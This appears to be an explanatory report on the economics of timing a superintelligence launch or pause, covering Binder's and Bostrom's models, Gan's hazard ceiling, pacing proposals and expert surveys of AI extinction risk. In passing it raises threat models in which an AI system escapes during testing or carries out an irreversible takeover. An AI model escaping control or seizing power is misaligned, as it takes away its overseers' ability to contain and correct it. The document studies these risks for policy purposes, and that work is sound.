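Suppose a company has built a superintelligent system that would end most other dangers to humanity if it worked as intended. A launch today has a 20 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe, and safety research lowers that chance by a tenth each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but it leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other AI systems.

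### Waiting for a safer launch

In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of this choice that Bostrom describes as "minimalist". Let p(t) be the probability that a launch at time t causes a catastrophe, and S(t) the chance that nothing else has destroyed civilisation by then. The chance that everything goes well is Q(t) = S(t)[1 − p(t)]. Since S falls at the background hazard rate λ, the proportional change in Q from waiting a little longer is

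$$\frac{Q'(t)}{Q(t)} = \frac{-p'(t)}{1-p(t)} - \lambda.$$

The company should wait while this is positive, which means while the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the background hazard. If p falls at a steady rate r, the gain is rp/(1 − p), and the waiting should end when

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}.$$

If the launch risk p falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105. With p at 20 percent, waiting improves the chance of a safe launch by about 2.6 percent a year. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the company should wait about 8 years, until the launch risk is 8.7 percent. This raises the overall chance of success from 80 to 84 percent. If the background hazard is only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is nearly 30 years, the launch risk falls to 0.9 percent, and the overall chance of success is 96 percent.

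The exact launch date matters little if the company estimates the hazard correctly. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, launching anywhere between year 5 and year 12 lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point compared with launching at the best time. But a company that waited nearly 30 years because it wrongly believed the hazard was 0.1 percent would have only a 74 percent chance of success, lower than if it had launched immediately.

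People who agree about the system can still disagree about when to launch it. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own background hazard at 1 percent a year and launch at a risk of 8.7 percent, even if the hazard to humanity as a whole is 0.1 percent a year and everyone else would want it to wait.

### Counting ordinary deaths

Binder's formula leaves out the people who die of old age or disease during the wait. Bostrom centres his analysis on those deaths. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and asks what would give them the longest and best lives.

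He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would develop medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

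The 97 percent figure is a threshold, not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. It compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't imply that people should accept such a risk when they could wait. If the risk started at 95 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best choice under Bostrom's own timing model would be to wait more than 15 years.

That model works like Binder's, except that the background hazard is each person's yearly chance of dying. Call this m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). With an initial launch risk of p₀ and pure time preference ρ, the best delay is

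$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+\rho+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table gives the delay in years for several speeds of safety progress.

| Initial launch risk | Time preference | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3% | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | none | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
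| 50% | 3% | 29 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | none | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 3% | 76 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls very fast, and often pointless if it falls very slowly.

The company in the example should now wait eight months instead of nearly 30 years, although its system has not changed. The difference comes from using a 2.5 percent chance of individual death instead of a 0.1 percent chance of extinction.

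However, a 2.5 percent annual death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. A constant 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that people die much sooner than they do, because most people alive today are young enough to have a low death rate for decades. With a death rate of 0.8 percent during the wait, the best delay is about 11 years, or perhaps 9 if we allow for today's population growing older. Bostrom's general point still holds, since 9 years is far shorter than 30, but the case for launching within months depends heavily on assuming a constant 2.5 percent.

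Time preference lengthens the delays in the table because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add. It can shorten them if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, since impatient people want the improvement soon. With a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, a 3 percent time preference raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years if life is no better afterwards. If life is ten times as good, the same time preference cuts the best delay from 9.1 to 4.1 years.

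The best date also differs from person to person. At the same 50 percent risk and with no time preference, the best wait is four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

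### A late, short pause

Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. They could probe it, adjust it and use it in their own work. Bostrom expects this faster progress to slow as the easiest improvements run out, so he favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

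Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent when the system is ready. Researchers halve it in six months, cut the remaining risk by a quarter over the following year, and then reduce it by only 5 percent a year. Without time preference, the optimal pause under Bostrom's formula is 18 months, which lowers the risk from 50 to 19 percent. Pausing instead for 18 months at an earlier stage, when research was lowering the risk by 5 percent a year, would have reduced it only to 46 percent.

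The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for a short pause. With the more realistic death rate of 0.8 percent, the best pause in this example lasts several years longer, because a remaining risk of 19 percent is still worth reducing, even if slowly.

The case for a late pause also depends on the finished system being harmless until the company deploys it. But a powerful system could escape during testing, or thieves could steal it. Bostrom allows for some danger of this kind by letting background mortality rise when AGI becomes possible, and finds that this increase shortens the best pause.

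### Future generations and other values

Critics object most strongly to leaving out future generations. Extinction would prevent all later lives, while a delay of a few decades would prevent hardly any. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003, showing that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. In discussion of the new paper, he replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. He left the analysis that includes future people to later work.

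Even modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. Suppose everyone were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and the death rate is Bostrom's original one, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

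People now alive also care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue, and some would find a world of 1,400-year lives repellent. Bostrom replies that concern for others can favor either a later or an earlier launch, because grandparents may want a later one for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This answers the worry about relatives fairly well, but not the wish that humanity not end, since no opposite wish offsets it.

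Another objection is that the threshold could permit a launch that was certain to kill most people. Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. A launch that killed 96 percent of humanity and gave everyone else 1,400 years of life would then meet the threshold, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that trade, which suggests that adding up years of life leaves out something important about killing.

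Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years at today's death rates. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Keeping the option to say no

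The timing formulas fix the launch date in advance. A company that learns more about the danger while it waits can do better, because it can cancel a launch that turns out to be too dangerous. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open, which is largest when one of the choices is irreversible.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth zero and life without the system is worth 30. There is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe and a 20 percent chance that it is fatal. Launching now has an expected value of 80. A year of testing costs 1 percent of the total value but reveals which kind of system it is. If the company launches only a safe system, the expected value is

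$$0.99 \times (0.8\times 100 + 0.2 \times 30) = 85.1.$$

The test is valuable only if the company would act on a bad result. If the company would launch whatever the result, the year would be a pure loss and the expected value would be 79.2. A weaker test that catches half of all fatal systems and never rejects a safe one would still raise the expected value to 82.2.

Bostrom builds a more detailed version in which the risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. A system's probability of failing a test equals its risk. The average risk starts at 50 percent, and if we ignore safety progress between tests, one pass lowers it to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80. The best time to launch then depends on the test results, with an early launch after repeated passes and a long delay after repeated failures.

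Option value can also be a reason not to pause, because a pause may be hard to end. A 10 percent chance that a year of testing becomes a permanent ban would lower the expected value in the example from 85.1 to 79.6, slightly less than that of launching now. A pause therefore needs credible ways both to stop a launch and to end the pause itself.

### Harms that only use reveals

Testing may miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a system. In that case, society learns nothing about them by waiting without using the system. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) and Joshua Gans (2025) study how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms.

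Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is harmful. If it is, it causes an average of one serious accident a year when the whole economy uses it, and a tenth as many when a tenth of the economy does. In one year at a tenth of full use, a harmful technology has only a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that reveals the harm. Slow adoption therefore also delays learning whether the technology is harmful, since ten years at that level provide the same evidence as one year of full use.

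Gradual adoption still helps if people need time to respond. If it takes six months to recognise the first accident and withdraw the technology, full use would cause an average of 0.5 more accidents in that time, while a tenth of full use would cause 0.05. This is a good reason to start small when accidents are recoverable.

Learning from use can be fatal when a catastrophe is unrecoverable. If one accident in ten destroys civilisation, the chance that a first accident happens and destroys it is 2 percent (20 percent times 10 percent). Slower adoption delays this risk but doesn't reduce it unless people use the extra time to learn about the danger in some other way.

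A regulator usually doesn't know whether useful evidence will come from laboratories or from experience. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo address this uncertainty in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). According to Gan's summary, a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning. This favours adjustable rules over a fixed ban or a fixed launch date.

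### A cap of 1 percent a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the American government to slow AI development. Shortly before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter on pacing that development.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting rule would reserve, for example, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that research, so they would gain little by disguising work on more capable systems as safety work. Instead of these quotas, a rule could bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research.

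The fourth option is a hazard ceiling. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk each company creates, and the government would limit it to, for example, 1 percent per month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if the government can carry it out well. Quotas slow development mostly in its early stages, when delay is least useful, whereas a ceiling slows it when the danger is high. A ceiling also rewards companies for choosing safer designs or withdrawing a system that misbehaves.

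Monthly risks add up quickly, especially across several companies. The table shows the probability of catastrophe if every company stays exactly at its limit.

| Period | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 16% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 59% |

The AI Futures Project chose 1 percent to fit an example, not because it considers that risk acceptable. In the example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers this to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40 percent is about 1 percent per company per month. But regulation is supposed to make the process take longer. If it took 30 months, the same monthly cap would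 allow a 59 percent chance of catastrophe, and keeping the total to 40 percent would require an average of about 0.6 percent per company per month.

A 1 percent monthly limit is far looser than the standards of other industries. The proposal compares it with the American aviation rule that the chance of a catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the event it covers would be far worse than the loss of an aircraft.

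Assessors might not be able to measure a monthly hazard, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that their judgements would be subjective. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A cap on near-term risk might also do little to encourage research with long-term benefits. Quotas are cruder, but an auditor can check them more easily.

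### What a ceiling and a deadline require

A government that worries about rivals wants to limit delay as well as danger. Gan asks when it can promise to do both. He caps the total hazard from all companies and requires every level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

His hazard equation takes the state and transition parts from the earlier one and multiplies both by a factor for safety research:

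$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}]\,e^{-S},$$

where F is again capability and S is safety knowledge. Raising S by ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the hazard of every later system. At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, a month of safety research raises S by σ = 0.086, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Devoting all computing power to safety makes learning only ȳ = 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

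Let a be the productivity of safety research relative to these figures. Before any protection, the final system's state hazard is h(1) = 2.82 a month, 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492. Safety knowledge must therefore reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. Even if every computer worked on safety from the start, S would be no more than aσȳ times the months available. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so both promises can hold only if

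$$a \geq \frac{4.05}{0.086 \times 2.74 \times 30} \approx 0.57.$$

If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both the risk below the ceiling and the delay within its limit. A government that can't rule out such low productivity has to raise the ceiling or allow more delay.

Meeting the 57 percent minimum isn't enough, because companies also need computing power to build the system. Gan therefore proposes a policy he calls learn-then-replay, in which companies put all their computing power into safety research for up to a year, then develop AI at the original pace. In his scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's wait, developing AI at the original pace uses 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety or customers.

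| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Value of services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the ceiling at a = 1 | none | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual safety share | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of computing into safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |

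Gan's main comparison is between a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and an 8 percent chance under the first learn-then-replay policy in the table, when productivity is only 0.69. That policy leaves customers with no service for 30 months, which would be very hard on companies that need revenue. Even under the cheapest policy, customers lose about half the value of their services over the first two years.

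The productivity of safety research, like the 75 percent, is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, in this case its estimate that regulation would lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the risk to fall to 40 percent. His model therefore can't provide independent evidence that safety research works.

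The results are sensitive to the 40 percent figure. If the AI Futures Project had said that regulation would lower the risk only to 60 percent, the same method would make safety research about 43 percent as productive, and no rule could meet both Gan's ceiling and his deadline. Gan describes his numbers as judgements rather than estimates. The method is more useful than the percentages because it shows what a government would need to know before making these promises.

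A ceiling on the hazard can also leave the probability of catastrophe high. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, that probability would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The learn-then-replay policies do much better because their hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the cumulative hazard would cap the probability of catastrophe more directly.

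### Pausing early or late

Gan's model gives a different answer from Bostrom's about when to pause. Suppose a pause adds m to safety knowledge each month. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead and w the hazard of keeping the current system running. If companies later repeat the path they would otherwise have followed, the first month of a pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about

$$mA - w.$$

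This resembles Binder's condition, which also compares a gain in safety with exposure. At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of research at the usual rate saves about 0.117. As systems grow more capable, w rises and A shrinks. After month 15.9, two months before the end, a pause with research at the usual rate does more harm than good.

A 12-month pause at the start that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Starting the pause later is better only if later research is much more useful. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start is month 9.2. Even then, the risk is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

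Bostrom favours a later pause partly because he expects research on the finished system to be especially productive and partly because his basic model places nearly all the danger from AI at deployment. In Gan's scenario, advanced systems are already dangerous inside the companies that build them. A late pause would be attractive if companies could reliably contain a finished system; otherwise, they would need to do much of the safety work before building it.

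A strict ceiling can cause an unplanned late pause. If safety research is half as productive as expected, Gan's basic version of the ceiling delays AI by 25 months instead of 12 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points, because companies spend those months running dangerous systems. Fixed quotas for computing power avoid the unplanned delay because their schedule doesn't depend on how productive the research is, but the danger can be much higher than the government expected.

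### Rivals, exemptions and pauses that never end

The most common objection to pacing is that a less careful rival would take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that the United States could give up part of this lead by slowing down, then speed up again if necessary. Slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy or steal, and time to improve security might even lengthen the lead.

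A rival matters less to the risk of an AI takeover when full-speed development is already very dangerous. Suppose full-speed development in the United States carries a 10 percent risk and pacing lowers it to 5 percent, but a rival that overtook the United States would carry a 20 percent risk. Pacing then lowers the total risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. If full speed instead carries a 75 percent risk, a reckless rival can't make a takeover much more likely, though a government might still object to the rival gaining so much power.

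Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push development into military projects with less public oversight. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a surveillance system that is itself dangerous.

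Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company the least risky kind, because it needs no new government powers and ends when a rival catches up. But it may last only a few months. A pause under an international agreement could last years, but it would be more likely to become permanent. He also suggests a compromise in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

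A pause on training may also leave companies with faster chips and better algorithms to use when it ends. Gan finds that this overhang can help. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because companies would later spend less time at each dangerous level. This advantage would shrink or become a disadvantage if the transition part of the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

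## Estimating the hazard from expert judgement

Most of the hazard rates in the previous sections were assumptions or judgements about a single scenario. To learn how large the hazard might be, researchers have surveyed thousands of AI specialists and practised forecasters. The median answers range from less than half a percent to 10 percent, depending on who answers and what the question covers.

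### The main surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents who were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

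AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the same question, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Answers varied widely, with quartiles of 1 percent and 25 percent according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

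The Forecasting Research Institute used a different method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For five months, 169 people worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. They included specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. According to a summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are out of date.

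The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, which then had 339 members. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's latest forecasts on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median estimate is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

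For Metaculus, the figures that Hadshar quotes are from 2022 and are also history.

| Source and date of the answers | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022, AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
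| Metaculus, 2022 | Extinction, by 2100 | 1.9% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 3.99% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

### From dated forecasts to a hazard path

A forecast for one date gives only a total, but the tournament collected forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe by two dates t₁ and t₂, the average hazard rate between them is

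$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1-P_1)-\ln(1-P_2)}{t_2-t_1}.$$

The experts gave extinction a probability of 0.02 percent by 2030 and 1.1 percent by 2050, which correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.0002 and 0.0111. The difference, spread over 20 years, is 0.054 percent a year. The table shows the results of the same calculation for each group and period. Each period runs to the end of the year the forecasters considered, so the first lasts about eight years for the tournament and four and a half for the 2026 panel.

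| Forecast | Yearly hazard to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, experts, 2022 | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Over 10% die, experts, 2022 | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Over 10% die, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Over 10% die, experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
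| Over 10% die, experts, 2026, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The experts' extinction hazard rises about 22-fold after 2030 and then falls by more than a quarter, while the superforecasters' is still rising in the second half of the century. The two groups therefore disagree about when the risk arises as well as how large it is. The experts' hazard is 200 times the superforecasters' before 2030 but less than 6 times theirs after 2050. Spreading the experts' 3 percent evenly over the period would give 0.039 percent a year, about 16 times the annual hazard they expected for the 2020s.

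A government can't combine the two 2026 paths into one without knowing how likely each is, and the institute's summary gives no risk figure for a third, middle scenario. The panel did answer a question about the three scenarios, but its answers aren't probabilities that the scenarios will come true. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, panellists were predicting what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030.

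All of these paths come from medians, which adds some distortion. The medians for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, so the path between them may not be one that any forecaster believes.

### Forecasting the arrival of advanced AI first

Another method is to forecast when advanced AI will arrive and, separately, how dangerous its arrival would be. Let F(t) be the probability that it has arrived by time t, and let q be the chance that its arrival causes a catastrophe at once. The probability of catastrophe by time t is then qF(t), the chance of survival is 1 − qF(t), and the hazard rate is

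$$\lambda(t) = \frac{q\,F'(t)}{1-qF(t)}.$$

When q is small, the hazard is highest in the years when arrival is most likely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it arrives by then, the median arrival year at 2050. This implies a 40 percent chance by 2050. If q, the probability of catastrophe given artificial general intelligence, is 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 4 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2100. The hazard is then 0.17 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards.

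If the experts moved their median year from 2050 to 2035 and changed nothing else, the probability by 2100 would still be 8 percent. But the hazard until 2035 would be 0.43 percent a year, more than twice as high as before, and later years would be safer. News about timelines can therefore change what a government should do now without changing the probability by 2100, which is the number surveys usually report.

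The arrival forecasts also depend on wording. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, down from 2061 in the first survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If q is 20 percent, each forecast implies a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by its date, but the average hazard until then is 0.59 percent a year for the first and 0.14 percent for the second.

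The formula also assumes that the danger is a pure transition risk, which comes at the moment of arrival. A follow-up to the tournament suggests that superforecasters disagree. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they gave a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, so they placed two thirds of the danger at least thirty years after arrival. The experts gave 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200, which places nearly all of the danger before 2100.

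These conditional answers need care, because the question as Hadshar quotes it doesn't say that AI has to be the cause. She observes that superforecasters raised their forecast of extinction from AI from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The change in wording could account for much of the increase, since in the main tournament they had already put extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1 percent.

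### How the question shapes the answer

The annual hazard implied by a probability of catastrophe depends on the period the probability covers. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey is similar, but that question has no end date. Ten percent over ten years is a hazard of 1.05 percent a year, and ten percent over a century is a tenth of that. The newspaper's summary changed the period to "this decade". If that means by the end of 2030, the hazard is about 2.5 percent a year.

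Survey respondents may also pay little attention to the period a question covers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers a version of its question limited to the next 100 years, and the median answer was again 5 percent. Either researchers think nearly all of the danger falls within a century, or they would have answered 5 percent for any period.

The definition of catastrophe can affect how the estimated hazard changes over time, as well as how high it is. In the superforecasters' estimates, the hazard of a catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of people falls slightly after 2050, while the hazard of extinction rises almost fivefold. By their estimates, about 4 percent of such catastrophes between 2031 and 2050 would leave almost nobody alive, compared with 25 percent after 2050. Using the broader definition to set a discount rate for extinction would greatly overstate the early danger,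 because most of those catastrophes would leave survivors who might rebuild.

Looser definitions of catastrophe give much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks they considered. A $100 billion loss would be serious, but the world economy would absorb it, so those answers are almost no evidence about the chance of extinction. Using a similarly loose definition, the median expert on the 2026 panel gives a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

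Whether a report gives the median or the mean also matters. Between 2023 and 2024, the AI Impacts median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The surveys are evidence that researchers have become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median a lot. Across all versions of the 2024 question, 51 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, so the median would have stayed below 10 if a few more of them had answered 5 percent.

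### Combining forecasters who disagree

Suppose one forecaster gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe over the next 50 years and another gives 50 percent. The average of the two probabilities is 26 percent. The cumulative hazards are 0.020 and 0.693, and their average, 0.357, gives a probability of 30 percent.

The gap widens over longer periods. If each forecaster expects a constant hazard, their probabilities over 200 years are 8 and 94 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 51 percent, and averaging the hazards gives 76 percent.

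If one of the two is right and nobody knows which, averaging the probabilities is correct. The calculation is the same as for the government that didn't know which of two constant hazards it faced. Averaging the hazards would be right only if the world kept switching at random between the two levels of danger.

Some forecasters prefer to average the odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The two forecasters give odds of 1 to 49 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5 percent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that ordinary averages mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 percent.

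The geometric mean works well when forecasters see the same evidence and make random errors around the same answer. It works less well when they disagree deeply, because one person who is almost certain of safety can outweigh everyone else. If the first forecaster said one in a million instead of 2 percent, the geometric mean would fall from 12.5 to 0.1 percent. Yet someone who thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should still put the risk at about 25 percent. A government that wants the expected loss therefore needs something closer to the mean than the median, if it considers the extreme answers credible.

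### Who answers

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts approached in 2024 replied, and their mean estimate was 18 percent. If the others would have answered 5 percent on average, the mean for the whole group would be about 6 percent, but nobody knows whether the others are less worried. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey as alarmist, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

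Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times that of the researchers in 2023. People who go to a talk about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most, but the slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may also have contributed to the difference.

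### What the resolved forecasts show

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but as individuals they couldn't beat simple rules such as assuming nothing changes or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group improved accuracy considerably.

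Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to the results AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

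Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they clearly aren't, since one surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, could explain them all. The results are a reason to prefer the experts' timelines, but someone can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about whether AI will kill people. Both groups expected faster progress than occurred in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technological progress.

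The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and beliefs about extinction risk were all close to zero. The institute therefore could not use short-term accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, and the eightfold gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 remains unresolved.

The tournament also measured skill on distant dates through reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the others would forecast. Those who predicted best tended to give lower risks. The median for the top fifth of superforecasters was 0.088 percent by 2100, and for the top fifth of experts it was 0.24 percent, though that group contained only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came entirely from predicting each other's forecasts. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts, so the scores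 may reflect familiarity more than insight into AI.

### Why the two sides disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to find out why people disagree about the risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about it, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. Both groups also forecast the chance that more than 60 percent of humanity dies within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 32 percent among the concerned and 1 percent among the sceptics, or roughly 0.5 and 0.013 percent a year respectively.

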